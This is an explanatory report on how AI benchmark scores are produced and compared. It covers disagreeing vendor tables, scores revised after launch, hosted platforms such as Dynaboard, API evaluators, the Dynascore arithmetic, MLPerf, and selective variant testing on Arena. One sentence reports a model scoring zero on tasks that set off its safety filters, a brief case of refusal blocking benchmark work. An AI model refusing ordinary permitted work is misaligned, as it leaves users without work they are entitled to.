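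Marie has no objection to copying a score if the source is clear and the test was the same. But the scores for one model, Claude Opus 5, show how much the tables could disagree:

| Benchmark | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |

A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains most of the difference in the first row. Anthropic had modified some of the OSWorld tasks and the grading, while OpenAI used a score from the official settings, on the tasks that work without internet access. This difference in setup favoured the model's own developer by about 5 points.

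The second row is harder to explain. Meta also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a much higher score than Anthropic did, 46.7% against 19.6%. Since models from two of Meta's rivals both scored more than 20 points higher in Meta's table, Meta probably used a different version of the test or a more generous scoring rule. Marie mentions these possibilities, along with differences in harness, tools and budgets, but can't tell which applied. Safeguards can also lower a score. Vellum notes that the older Claude Fable 5 got zero on AutomationBench tasks that triggered its safety filters.

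OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads in three of the six rows in OpenAI's coding table. One is an internal OpenAI test. Another is DeepSWE, where the table leaves out Muse Spark 1.3, which scored slightly higher. The third is Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 66. TechSpot reports that Anthropic had also published a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, and OpenAI's table leaves that out too. Both omissions helped Astra, though there can be fair reasons to omit a model that is a few days old or has different safeguards.

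Astra trails a Claude model by 0.2 to 1.1 points in the other three rows, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing those results. One of the three is a coding index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

Other independent results also put Astra slightly behind on software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but trails 164 to 167 on software engineering. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private company code. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8% and Astra second, though ten tasks are too few to settle a close ranking. OpenAI's individual scores may all be right, but the claim that Astra was best depended on which tests and rivals a reader counted.

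Matching published scores don't always confirm each other, either. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists Astra at 53.3% on the previous version of FrontierCode, Cognition's coding benchmark, the same score that OpenAI reports. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions for that test, such as to avoid unrelated changes and follow the project's conventions, and says it did not optimise them for the benchmark. Two separate runs of an agent would rarely match to a tenth of a percentage point, so the two companies are probably reporting the same run.

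These tables soon went out of date. Cognition's benchmark got a harder version 2.0 in October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Astra scored 42.8%. The highest score in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is now 79.0%, which Meta reported for its own model, Muse Wonder.

### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI also changed some of Astra's published scores on launch day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement page. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

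Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% and later returned to 87.8%. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private, so these scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers, and the drop of almost ten points was a difference of four correct answers. Two Claude models gained between 1 and 2 points on a health benchmark, so not every change helped OpenAI.

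OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, also measured 99.9% when Astra had a particularly powerful harness, but 63% with the benchmark's standard one. This makes the score one of the few from that launch that an independent tester both confirmed and qualified, since about 37 points depended on the harness. OpenAI disclosed its choice of harness in a footnote, saying that it changes two settings to match real use more closely and does not target the benchmark. Even at 63%, Astra was well ahead of every other publicly available model.

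### When the scores agree and the picture doesn't

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report and on a wider set. According to Live in the Future, V4 looked competitive with its rivals on DeepSeek's benchmarks even when CAISI ran them. On the wider set, it fell behind by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and by 18 points on PortBench, which CAISI designed so that developers could not train for it.

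A study that compared only the scores in DeepSeek's report with CAISI's scores on the same benchmarks could have found close agreement and missed both those gaps. But CAISI also chose its benchmarks, and another wider set would have produced gaps of a different size.

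## How does a hosted platform score a submitted model?

In the disputes over o3 and the September 2026 coding tables, outsiders could see the scores but not the runs behind them. In hosted evaluation, a platform, rather than the developer, runs the benchmark.

Facebook AI and Stanford University launched one such platform, Dynaboard, in May 2021. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes four problems the platform was designed to solve. Other researchers often can't reproduce a self-reported score. Many can't run the leading model at all, because they lack the hardware, even when the weights are free. Old models also have no scores on new datasets or under new metrics, which are the problems of backward and forward compatibility from the chemistry example. Dynaboard addresses all four by keeping the model and running it again whenever someone needs a new result.

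### From upload to leaderboard

To submit a model that labels reviews as positive, negative or neutral, a developer first writes a handler, a short program that receives a review in Dynaboard's format, passes it to the model and returns the model's label. For a model based on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, this takes about ten lines of code. Because the handlers for all sentiment models accept the same input, Dynaboard can run an old model on a new dataset without its developer's help.

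The developer tests the handler with a command-line tool called Dynalab, then uploads the handler and the model together. Ma and colleagues also ask for a model card, a short document that describes the model. The card helps readers understand what the platform tested but doesn't affect the score.

The platform then runs the uploaded model on every dataset for the task. All models get the same data, scoring code and limits on computing power, so their scores are reproducible and comparable. The two chemistry models with 410 correct answers each would have received the same score. The developer still writes the handler and could use it to clean up the text or combine the votes of several small models. But these steps would have to run on every dataset, and they would probably affect the speed and memory use that Dynaboard also measures.

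The platform tests robustness by adding spelling mistakes or rewording phrases and checking whether the model changes its prediction. It tests fairness the same way, by replacing "he" with "they", or "James" with "Jamal". The first versions of these tests were crude, and a baseline that gave the same answer to every question scored 100% on both. As with the reworded chemistry questions, saved outputs aren't enough, because the platform has to run the model on the altered text. Forward compatibility therefore requires the model itself. If researchers invent a better fairness test, the platform can apply it to every model it has kept.

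Finally, the platform ranks the models on a public leaderboard by Dynascore, an adjustable mix of accuracy and the other measurements. Visitors can also type in their own sentences and see how a model responds, without owning a server.

The first leaderboard was mainly a trial of the system. Ma and colleagues themselves trained well-known models such as BERT, T5 and DeBERTa for each task, so the results did not test any outside developer's claims. DeBERTa came first on all four tasks, and the models ranked in roughly the same order as on SuperGLUE, an older leaderboard.

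### Who chooses the datasets

Dynaboard began with four tasks. For each task, some datasets counted towards the ranking, while the platform ran the others only for information.

| Task | Datasets that counted towards the ranking | Additional datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | SNLI, two parts of MNLI, three rounds of ANLI | Development sets of the same benchmarks, HANS, stress tests, Winogender |
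| Question answering | SQuAD, AdversarialQA | AdversarialQA's development set, 12 sets from the MRQA contests |
| Sentiment analysis | SST3, DynaSent | Development sets of the same benchmarks, Amazon and Yelp reviews |
| Hate speech detection | Learning From The Worst | Its development set, HateCheck |

Researchers known as task owners chose the datasets and set their weights. The people who created the four tasks, named in a second Facebook AI announcement (2021), worked at universities and the Turing Institute. One of them, Christopher Potts of Stanford, also helped design Dynaboard.

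A model could rank first for hate speech detection and still do badly on HateCheck, because HateCheck did not affect the ranking. The model's developer could not hide the weak result, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would miss it.

Ma and colleagues write that on Dynaboard "it is no longer possible for people to cherrypick results", because the same model runs on every dataset. That claim holds for choosing datasets after the test. A developer who submits a question-answering model gets results on all 15 datasets in the table's second row. The developer can still quote only the best four in a press release, but anyone can look up the other 11.

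The claim does not cover choices developers make before the upload. A developer can train several versions, test them privately and submit the best one. Private testing was easy because many of the datasets, such as SQuAD's development set, were already public.

Dynaboard also has task owners, rather than developers, choose the datasets. This is an improvement because task owners usually have less to gain from a particular model's success, but their choices can still decide a close contest. In question answering, DeBERTa averaged 76.25 and ELECTRA-large 76.07 across the two ranking datasets on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping answers. Unless DeBERTa scored higher on both datasets, ELECTRA-large would have ranked first on one of them.

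### Earlier and later platforms

Organisers were running other people's programs long before 2021, often because they could not hand out the data. Hanbury, Hopfgartner and colleagues, in *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2018), review a series of such projects discussed at a workshop. They contrast the usual practice of sending the data to the algorithms with sending the algorithms to the data. The second approach suits medical records that must stay private, collections too large to download, and data that changes by the minute.

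MIREX, a contest for software that analyses music, has had participants upload their programs since 2005 because copyright law prevents its organisers from distributing the recordings. The main organiser runs the programs by hand.

A platform called TIRA automated the process. Participants install their software on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on TIRA's servers. TIRA then copies the machine into an environment without internet access, runs the software on the hidden test data, saves the output and deletes the copy. These steps prevent the software from sending out the test data it reads.

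PAN, a series of contests on analysing the authorship and originality of texts, adopted TIRA in 2012 so that it could run old programs on new datasets. It has since collected more than 150 programs. Backward compatibility was therefore an established idea before Dynaboard. Ma and colleagues claim only that Dynaboard is the first single system to solve all the problems they address.

A hosted platform can still allow selective reporting. In VISCERAL, a series of tests on medical scans, the organisers took over each participant's virtual machine and ran the test, but participants could choose whether their results appeared on the leaderboard. Hanbury and colleagues suggest that organisers may need to let companies remove poor results, because a bad score can damage their reputation. Dynaboard's protection against submitters choosing their datasets depends on its rule of running every dataset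 and showing every result, which a platform can adopt or drop.

Other platforms let the organisers of each contest decide what participants submit. CodaLab's contests mostly took files of answers. Its successor, Codabench, accepts either answers or code (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, *Codabench*, 2021). Submitted code runs in a software environment that the organisers specify, on the platform's machines or the organisers' own. It has no access to the correct answers. Organisers also decide whether the leaderboard shows all of a participant's submissions or only the best one.

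*EvalAI* (2019) describes a platform that accepts either a model's answers or the packaged model. It needs the model for tasks such as exploring a simulated house to find out the colour of a car, because it has to run the model in test houses that participants haven't seen. Organisers can also score submissions on their own servers, as in a contest on faster MRI scans, where EvalAI published the leaderboard without ever having the correct answers.

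Hugging Face went furthest in letting people other than a model's developer decide to test it. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022) introduced a service that let anyone run a test on Hugging Face's site, using any of more than 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets. Two of Dynaboard's designers, Tristan Thrush and Douwe Kiela, worked on the service. It sent the result to the model's owner, who decided whether to display it on the model's page, but the result was public by default even if the owner rejected it.

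| Platform | What the participant submits | Who runs the model | Who sees the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIREX | A program | The organisers | The organisers |
| TIRA | Software on a virtual machine | The platform | The organisers and the platform |
| CodaLab contests | Usually a file of answers | Usually the participant | Participants see the questions but not the answers |
| Codabench | Answers or code | The participant, the platform or the organisers | Participants see the questions if they submit answers |
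| EvalAI | Answers or a packaged model | The participant, the platform or the organisers | Organisers can hide the answers even from the platform |
| Dynaboard | A model and its handler | The platform | The platform, and everyone if the dataset is public |
| Evaluation on the Hub | Nothing: users pick a model already on the site | Hugging Face | Everyone, if the dataset is public |

### What became of Dynabench

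Dynaboard was part of Dynabench, a platform where people write questions that the current best models get wrong. Those questions become the next round of test data, so Dynabench especially needed to run old models on new datasets. By September 2021, Dynabench had added tasks on translation and on questions about images, and that month Facebook AI let other researchers create their own tasks on the platform.

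Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of machine-learning hardware. By then, the platform's more than 1,800 registered users had contributed over 500,000 examples. Its focus later moved from comparing models to comparing datasets. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes 2023 contests hosted on Dynabench, in which participants competed on tasks such as choosing which training data to buy. MLCommons later merged the teams behind Dynabench and those contests into one working group.

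In mid-2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page listed among the group's goals three new Dynabench tasks a year and a "sustainable funding model for ongoing research". Hanbury and colleagues warned in 2018 that hosted platforms tend to outlast their project funding. Backward compatibility depends on funding because a platform can retest old models only while someone pays for the servers.

Even a successful platform can close. Codabench reports that CodaLab shut down its contests after 13 years and millions of submissions. Letournel (2026) told users in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* that CodaLab stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026. Organisers can move a contest to Codabench, which reads CodaLab's files. Codabench was receiving over 1,000 submissions a day by the end of 2025.

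### When the developer keeps the model

Dynaboard was designed for developers who could and would upload their models, but developers now often can't or won't. Its memory scores were based on a limit of 16 gigabytes. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 1,630 gigabytes, about a hundred times that limit. An evaluator with enough money can still run a model that large if its weights are public, but the developers of most leading models keep the weights secret.

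Evaluators therefore usually test such models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send questions to a model on someone else's servers and receive its answers. The evaluator controls the questions, prompt and scoring, while the developer, or a company that hosts the model for customers, controls the hardware and software that run it.

API access has an advantage over uploads because the developer doesn't have to submit anything. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can usually buy access, test the model and publish the result, even if the developer objects. A developer can still avoid a test by not releasing the model. Epoch AI, for example, has no results of its own for models that companies use only internally.

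The evaluator also has to send the test questions to computers it doesn't control. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own API often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other hosting companies do, so an evaluator with private questions may prefer another host. Many companies host open-weight models, but an evaluator has much less choice with a proprietary one.

With an API, the evaluator may not know whether the model received the right settings. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the model performed the same at all three because the intermediary relaying the requests had not passed on the setting correctly. Epoch AI noticed this because it was comparing hosting companies, whereas an evaluator that ran one level through one company would have seen only a plausible score.

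### Two current evaluators

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results on others from leaderboards and developers, keeping the two kinds in separate tables. For its own tests, it uses an open-source harness called Inspect and gives every model the same prompt on a given benchmark. It adds no standing instructions and uses each model's default API temperature. It repeats most tests, typically 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and publishes the average with its standard error.

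Epoch AI also publishes code very close to what it ran, along with the full record of most runs. Anyone can read a model's answer to each question and see how the harness scored it. Epoch AI requires visitors to pass a test that blocks automated programs, to keep the questions out of training data. For FrontierMath, the public can see records for only ten questions because the others are private.

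Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives each benchmark a fixed weight of 5 to 15%. The benchmarks and weights are the same for every model, so a developer can't leave out a benchmark on which its model does badly. For one of the nine, AutomationBench, the company uses 657 private tasks.

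Artificial Analysis also discloses how it handles failed requests. It tries each one up to 30 times, and its staff review any question that still has no answer. The company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures.

The company says it tests all models under identical conditions, but the settings can differ. Models that reason before answering run at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value, and the maximum reply length is whatever each developer allows. Epoch AI similarly uses default temperatures. Each evaluator applies one rule to every model, and that rule gives developers some influence over the settings. This is a sensible way to avoid handicapping a model, though it is looser than Dynaboard's uniform conditions.

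| What Dynaboard guaranteed | Epoch AI's own tests | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions and scoring for every model on a benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Someone other than the developer chooses the benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Same hardware for every model | No | No |
| Evaluator holds a copy of the model | Not for proprietary models | Not for proprietary models |
| Old models can take new tests | While the evaluator can still access them | While the evaluator can still access them |

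Both evaluators thus keep the parts of the 2021 design that concern the test but lose most of those that concern the model. They also measure speed differently. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis measures the speed that customers experience, which depends on the hosting company as well as the model.

For some open-weight models, Artificial Analysis controls the model by running its own copy. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it uses the results to check companies that host the same model. It publishes the processors, software versions and launch settings for its copy, so another laboratory with similar hardware could set up the same test.

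The check uses 500 tasks on calling software functions, each run 3 times, 250 hard exam questions, each run 10 times, and 25 questions about long documents, each run 25 times. The repetition reduces the effect of chance and brings the total to 4,625 attempts per hosting company. Artificial Analysis divides each of the company's three scores by the score of Artificial Analysis's own reference copy and averages the ratios. For example, if the company's version scores 57%, 30% and 45% where the reference copy scores 60%, 30% and 50%, the ratios are 95%, 100% and 90%, and the company's result is 95%. Artificial Analysis then calculates a margin of error to see whether the shortfall could be due to chance.

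An evaluator can't make the same check on a proprietary model, because it has no copy of its own to use as the reference.

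## What does testing on identical hardware add?

The chemistry model should score about 82% on any machine that can run it, but its speed depends heavily on the machine. If one developer reports 50 answers per second and another reports 20, the first may have a better processor. Dynaboard ran every model on the same kind of cloud machine, so differences in speed and memory use came from the models and the code their developers submitted with them.

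### How much the machine matters

In *MLModelScope* (2020), Dakkak, Li and colleagues ran one image-recognition model, Inception-v3, on nine machines rented from Amazon, with the same software on each. Classifying a million images cost between $1.45 and $5.95. Together with the hourly rents, those costs imply speeds from about 5 to 570 images per second, a hundredfold range.

The software framework also affects speed. On one of those machines, the same two steps of another model, AlexNet, took 1.95 milliseconds in one framework and 2.63 in another.

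A reader can't correct for hardware differences with a simple conversion factor, because the same machine isn't always faster. *The Design and Implementation of a Scalable DL Benchmarking Platform* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) timed AlexNet when the machine had to load the model before using it. An IBM machine with an older graphics processor (GPU) beat an Amazon machine with a newer one, because the IBM machine copied the model to the GPU faster.

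The order of the models can also change with batch size. On the Amazon machine, GoogLeNet took 6.05 milliseconds to classify one image and Inception v2 took 6.28. In large batches, Inception v2 classified 2,032 images per second and GoogLeNet 952.

Dynaboard therefore had to choose one way of running the models. It used ordinary processors without GPUs, gave each model one example at a time and measured throughput, the number of examples processed per second. Ma and colleagues chose this setup because GPUs were still too expensive for most real-time uses in 2021. The platform also measured memory use at regular intervals and averaged the readings over the run. An average can hide a short peak, and the peak determines whether a model fits on a given machine.

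These choices suited small models on cheap servers. They would be a poor guide to how a current language model performs, since it typically serves many users at once on GPUs. But they showed differences that don't appear in an accuracy ranking. In natural language inference, ALBERT scored 67.29 and T5 scored 67.16, but ALBERT used 2.18 gigabytes of memory and T5 used 10.62.

### How Dynascore combines the measurements

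To rank the models, Dynaboard had to decide how much a gigabyte or an extra example per second is worth. Dynascore borrows an idea from economics. If developers accept a slower model in return for one more point of performance, the speed they give up indicates what they think a point is worth. The calculation has five steps:

1. Order the models by performance.
2. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in a metric, such as throughput, by the difference in performance, and ignore the sign.
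3. Average these ratios to get the metric's exchange rate.
4. Divide each model's value on the metric by the exchange rate, which converts it into points of performance.
5. Take a weighted average, with half the weight on performance and the rest split equally among the other metrics.

When there are four other metrics, each gets a weight of one eighth. Less memory use is better, so the calculation uses memory saved, which is 16 gigabytes minus the amount used.

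For natural language inference, the exchange rate for throughput comes from six pairs. The table's majority baseline always gives the most common answer, and FastText is an older, much simpler model.

| Neighbouring pair | Difference in performance | Difference in throughput | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 0.47 | 1.82 | 3.87 |
| RoBERTa and ALBERT | 1.78 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ALBERT and T5 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 19.23 |
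| T5 and BERT | 2.34 | 2.29 | 0.98 |
| BERT and majority baseline | 32.41 | 67.94 | 2.10 |
| Majority baseline and FastText | 1.12 | 3.39 | 3.03 |

The ratios add up to 29.41, so the average is about 4.90. One point of performance is therefore worth 4.90 examples per second. The same calculation for the other metrics gives DeBERTa's score:

| Metric | DeBERTa's value | Exchange rate | Contribution to Dynascore |
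|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 69.54 | 1 | 34.77 |
| Throughput | 7.41 | 4.90 | 0.19 |
| Memory saved | 10.29 | 12.02 | 0.11 |
| Fairness | 91.97 | 5.51 | 2.09 |
| Robustness | 75.70 | 6.48 | 1.46 |

The total is about 38.6, while Ma and colleagues published 38.83. Rounding in their table probably explains part of the difference, because dividing by a gap as small as 0.13 magnifies any rounding error.

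### Is the exchange rate believable?

ALBERT and T5 account for 19.23 of the 29.41, about two thirds of the throughput rate, only because their performance is so close. Without that pair, the throughput rate would be about 2.04, and speed would count for more than twice as much. The memory rate would fall from 12.02 to 1.44, so memory would count for about eight times as much.

A gap of 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many language datasets are too small for even a 0.1-point difference to be significant. They ignore gaps below 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero, and concede that a higher threshold could change the rankings. They kept the threshold fixed to avoid confusing users.

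This pair also doesn't show developers trading speed for performance, because ALBERT is both more accurate and faster than T5. In such cases, Ma and colleagues assume that the gain in performance would have required giving up that much speed if the two models had been equally useful overall, so the sign doesn't matter. The assumption covers two of the six pairs in this table, and those two make up about three quarters of the total.

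The weakest entries, the majority baseline and FastText, also account for 27.55 of the 38.89 behind the robustness rate. Few people would consider using either for this task, but they largely determine how much robustness counts when DeBERTa is compared with RoBERTa.

Dropping the ALBERT and T5 pair from every rate doesn't change the order of the top five models, although DeBERTa's lead over RoBERTa shrinks from about 0.2 points to 0.1 and ALBERT's lead over T5 grows from 0.2 to 0.9.

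The order is so stable partly because speed and memory barely affect the scores. Performance has half the nominal weight but supplies 90% of DeBERTa's score, while throughput and memory together supply 0.3 points. At the same exchange rates, doubling DeBERTa's speed would raise its score no more than 0.4 extra points of performance would.

Fairness and robustness scores have a different problem, because the majority baseline gets 100 on both by ignoring its input. In sentiment analysis, this helps give the baseline a Dynascore of 57.94, above FastText's 57.39, even though its performance is 35.93 and FastText's is 53.32. Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight partly to keep such useless but efficient models from ranking too high.

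They also had a reason not to use z-scores, a common way to combine unlike measurements by expressing each one as its distance from the average in standard deviations. On the language-inference data, z-scores would have ranked the majority baseline above BERT, T5 and FastText. Dynascore at least ranks the baseline below every modern model.

Their main reply is that the exchange rates are "only a starting point", because visitors can change the weights and watch the ranking update. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight towards speed and memory on the sentiment leaderboard, FastText rose from last place to third. Changing a metric's weight is mathematically the same as changing its exchange rate, so a visitor who notices the effect of a near-tie can undo it. In this case, the visitor would have to raise the weight on memory about eightfold relative to performance.

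A Dynascore also changes when someone adds a model, because the new model creates new pairs. Ma and colleagues therefore ask developers to quote a Dynascore only with the date, the datasets and the weights. The separate measurements of speed and memory don't change when a model is added, and an engineer with a fixed memory limit can use them without an exchange rate.

### MLPerf: the same model on different machines

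MLPerf, a family of speed tests organised by MLCommons, reverses Dynaboard's design. Its main tests run the same model on different hardware because their purpose is to compare machines. Chipmakers and cloud companies run the tests themselves, so the results are self-reported, but the rules are much stricter than those for a typical release table.

According to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), MLPerf supplies the dataset, the accuracy check and a load generator, which sends requests to the machine and times the replies. The submitter supplies everything else. The closed division is meant for direct comparisons, so all submitters must run an equivalent version of the same model, without retraining it, and reach a minimum accuracy. The open division allows other models, but its results are generally not comparable.

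The load generator can send requests one at a time, at random intervals like visitors to a website, or all at once. A buyer can therefore look at the case closest to their own, whereas Dynaboard offered only one case.

MLPerf also sets a minimum number of requests, so that a few lucky replies can't decide the result. To claim that 99% of replies arrive within a time limit, a submitter needs enough requests to pin down that percentage to within 0.05 points, with 99% confidence:

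*N* = 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0005² ≈ 263,000

Several checks are meant to detect cheating. One compares the machine's speed on repeated and unrepeated requests, to see if it is storing old answers. Another changes the random sequence of requests, in case the submitter tuned the machine to the usual one. Submitters then review each other's work. Of more than 600 entries in the 2019 round, 595 passed.

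For the phone version of the benchmark, *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes auditors who install the submitter's software on a factory-reset phone, repeat the test and accept the submitted result if their own is within 5% of it. The version for scientific supercomputers, described in *MLPerf HPC* (2021), times the training of models. It lets submitters rerun their entries during the review with settings borrowed from a competitor, which reduces the advantage of whoever had the most time for tuning.

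MLPerf shows that developers can run their own tests and still produce results that others can check, if they use common measuring code and accept an audit. But MLPerf doesn't prevent selective reporting, because submitters choose which tests to enter. In the April 2026 round, only Nvidia entered every model test, as taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, and Google did not submit its current chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* adds that Nvidia, AMD and Intel each highlighted different models and configurations, so their results are only partly comparable.

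MLPerf Inference also has no overall score. Its designers considered any weighting of the tasks too subjective, and a machine built for image recognition need not do well at translation. Omitting the score avoids Dynascore's problems but leaves buyers to weigh the results themselves.

MLPerf Endpoints, a newer version of MLPerf, can test a service without access to the machine behind it (MLCommons, 2026). The tester gives the load generator a web address. The results chart shows how total output falls as each user gets faster replies, and it contains only measured points, with no curve between them.

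NVIDIA (2026) used the first full round, in November, to compare its new Vera Rubin system with the older GB300 on the open-weight model Kimi K3. Both systems gave each user at least 50 tokens per second. Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second in total on 100.9 kilowatts, and GB300 produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. That is 410 tokens per second per kilowatt for Vera Rubin and 37 for GB300, an elevenfold gain.

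The two systems had 32 and 48 processors, which is why NVIDIA divided the results by power. Vera Rubin was also handling 1,024 requests at once, compared with 48 for GB300. Vera Rubin was slower to start replying, with 90% of its replies beginning within 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for GB300. MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result when NVIDIA published the comparison.

### What replaces identical hardware for API models

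An evaluator that reaches a model through an API can't measure its memory use. It can time the replies, but the times depend on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, as well as on the model. Evaluators therefore report the price and response time that a customer gets.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives these figures for Anthropic's model, released in November 2026, at its highest reasoning setting:

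| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score on the company's combined index | 65, the highest of 74 models |
| Price per million tokens | $8 for input, $40 for output |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 275 million (median for comparable models: 72.8 million) |
| Average cost per task | $26.54 |
| Average time per task | 44.1 minutes |
| Wait before the answer begins | 232 seconds |

The model with the highest score, 65, was also the most expensive per task of the 73 models that Artificial Analysis ranked on cost. A buyer who saw only the score would miss that, just as one who saw only accuracy would have missed T5's memory use.

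The cost of a task can't be calculated from token prices alone. The index required 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred times the number of output tokens. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored, and the listed discount for Fable 5.2 is 98%. The input would cost about $226,000 at full price and about $4,500 if the discount applied to all of it, while the output costs $11,000 either way. The total therefore depends mainly on how much of the input qualifies for the discount.

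A model with a higher price per token can cost the same or less to run if it uses fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tests at maximum effort, Astra used a third as many tokens, cost about the same per task and scored 2 points higher. On the broader index, the two models scored the same, but Astra cost more because its token savings were too small to offset its higher price.

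Cost per task is usually a better figure than token count for comparing models, because developers divide text into tokens differently and even two monitoring tools can count the same request differently. But cost depends on the reasoning budget, which is how much the model may write while working out an answer. One model run at five effort levels has five scores and five costs, so a fair comparison has to state the level or show the whole range.

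Customers can also pay for speed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that a Fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. A speed measurement therefore needs to be reported with the service level, and also with the date, because a provider can change its hardware or prices at any time.

Buyers can choose which company hosts an open-weight model, but a fast or cheap host may be delivering a worse version. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 hosted services scored significantly lower than the company's own copies of the models. Two services running GLM-5.3 Flash produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference copy at the same settings. That would make them look faster and cheaper per task, but they scored about 48.5% on a set of hard exam questions, against 55.4%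 for the reference. Another service cut off replies from the larger GLM-5.3 at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6%, against 63.6% for the reference.

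## Can a developer still pick its best score on a hosted platform?

A platform can run every model under identical conditions and still publish a misleading ranking if some developers get more tries than others. A developer with many tries can test several variants and list only the best. It can also submit repeatedly to the same hidden test and use the scores to work out some of the answers.

Most of the evidence on variants comes from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena.

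### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers at Berkeley and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or for a tie. By spring 2025, the site had collected over 3 million votes.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe in detail. It gives each model a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other. If A's rating is *D* points higher than B's, A should win with probability

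1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A model with a 17-point lead wins 52% of the time, one with a 50-point lead wins 57%, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

Ratings also vary by chance, because each rating comes from only a sample of voters and prompts. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

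### Meta's 27 variants

Singh and colleagues studied records of about 2 million votes and leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. These records left out unreleased models, which appear on the site under code names. To find them, the researchers wrote a script that collected 5,864 pairings between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them.

On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images, and none from a university. The counts are approximate, because models' replies about their own identity are unreliable. For example, several of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The researchers attributed a few of Meta's variants on the basis of a single reply, and could not identify the developers of another 14 models.

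Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. They call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. LMArena (Arena's name at the time) disputes both points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. But LMArena also promised that a future version of the rules would state this explicitly, which suggests that the existing rules were not clear.

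### How much a developer gains

Singh and colleagues could not see how the private variants scored, so they simulated the gain from choosing the best one. In a summary box, they report that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and appendix they report that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These results are inconsistent because, under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain.

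The formula in the appendix supports the lower figure. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of *σ*ₜ and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of *σ*ₙ, the expected gain from the best of *N* variants is about

√(*σ*ₜ² + *σ*ₙ²) × √(2 ln *N*)

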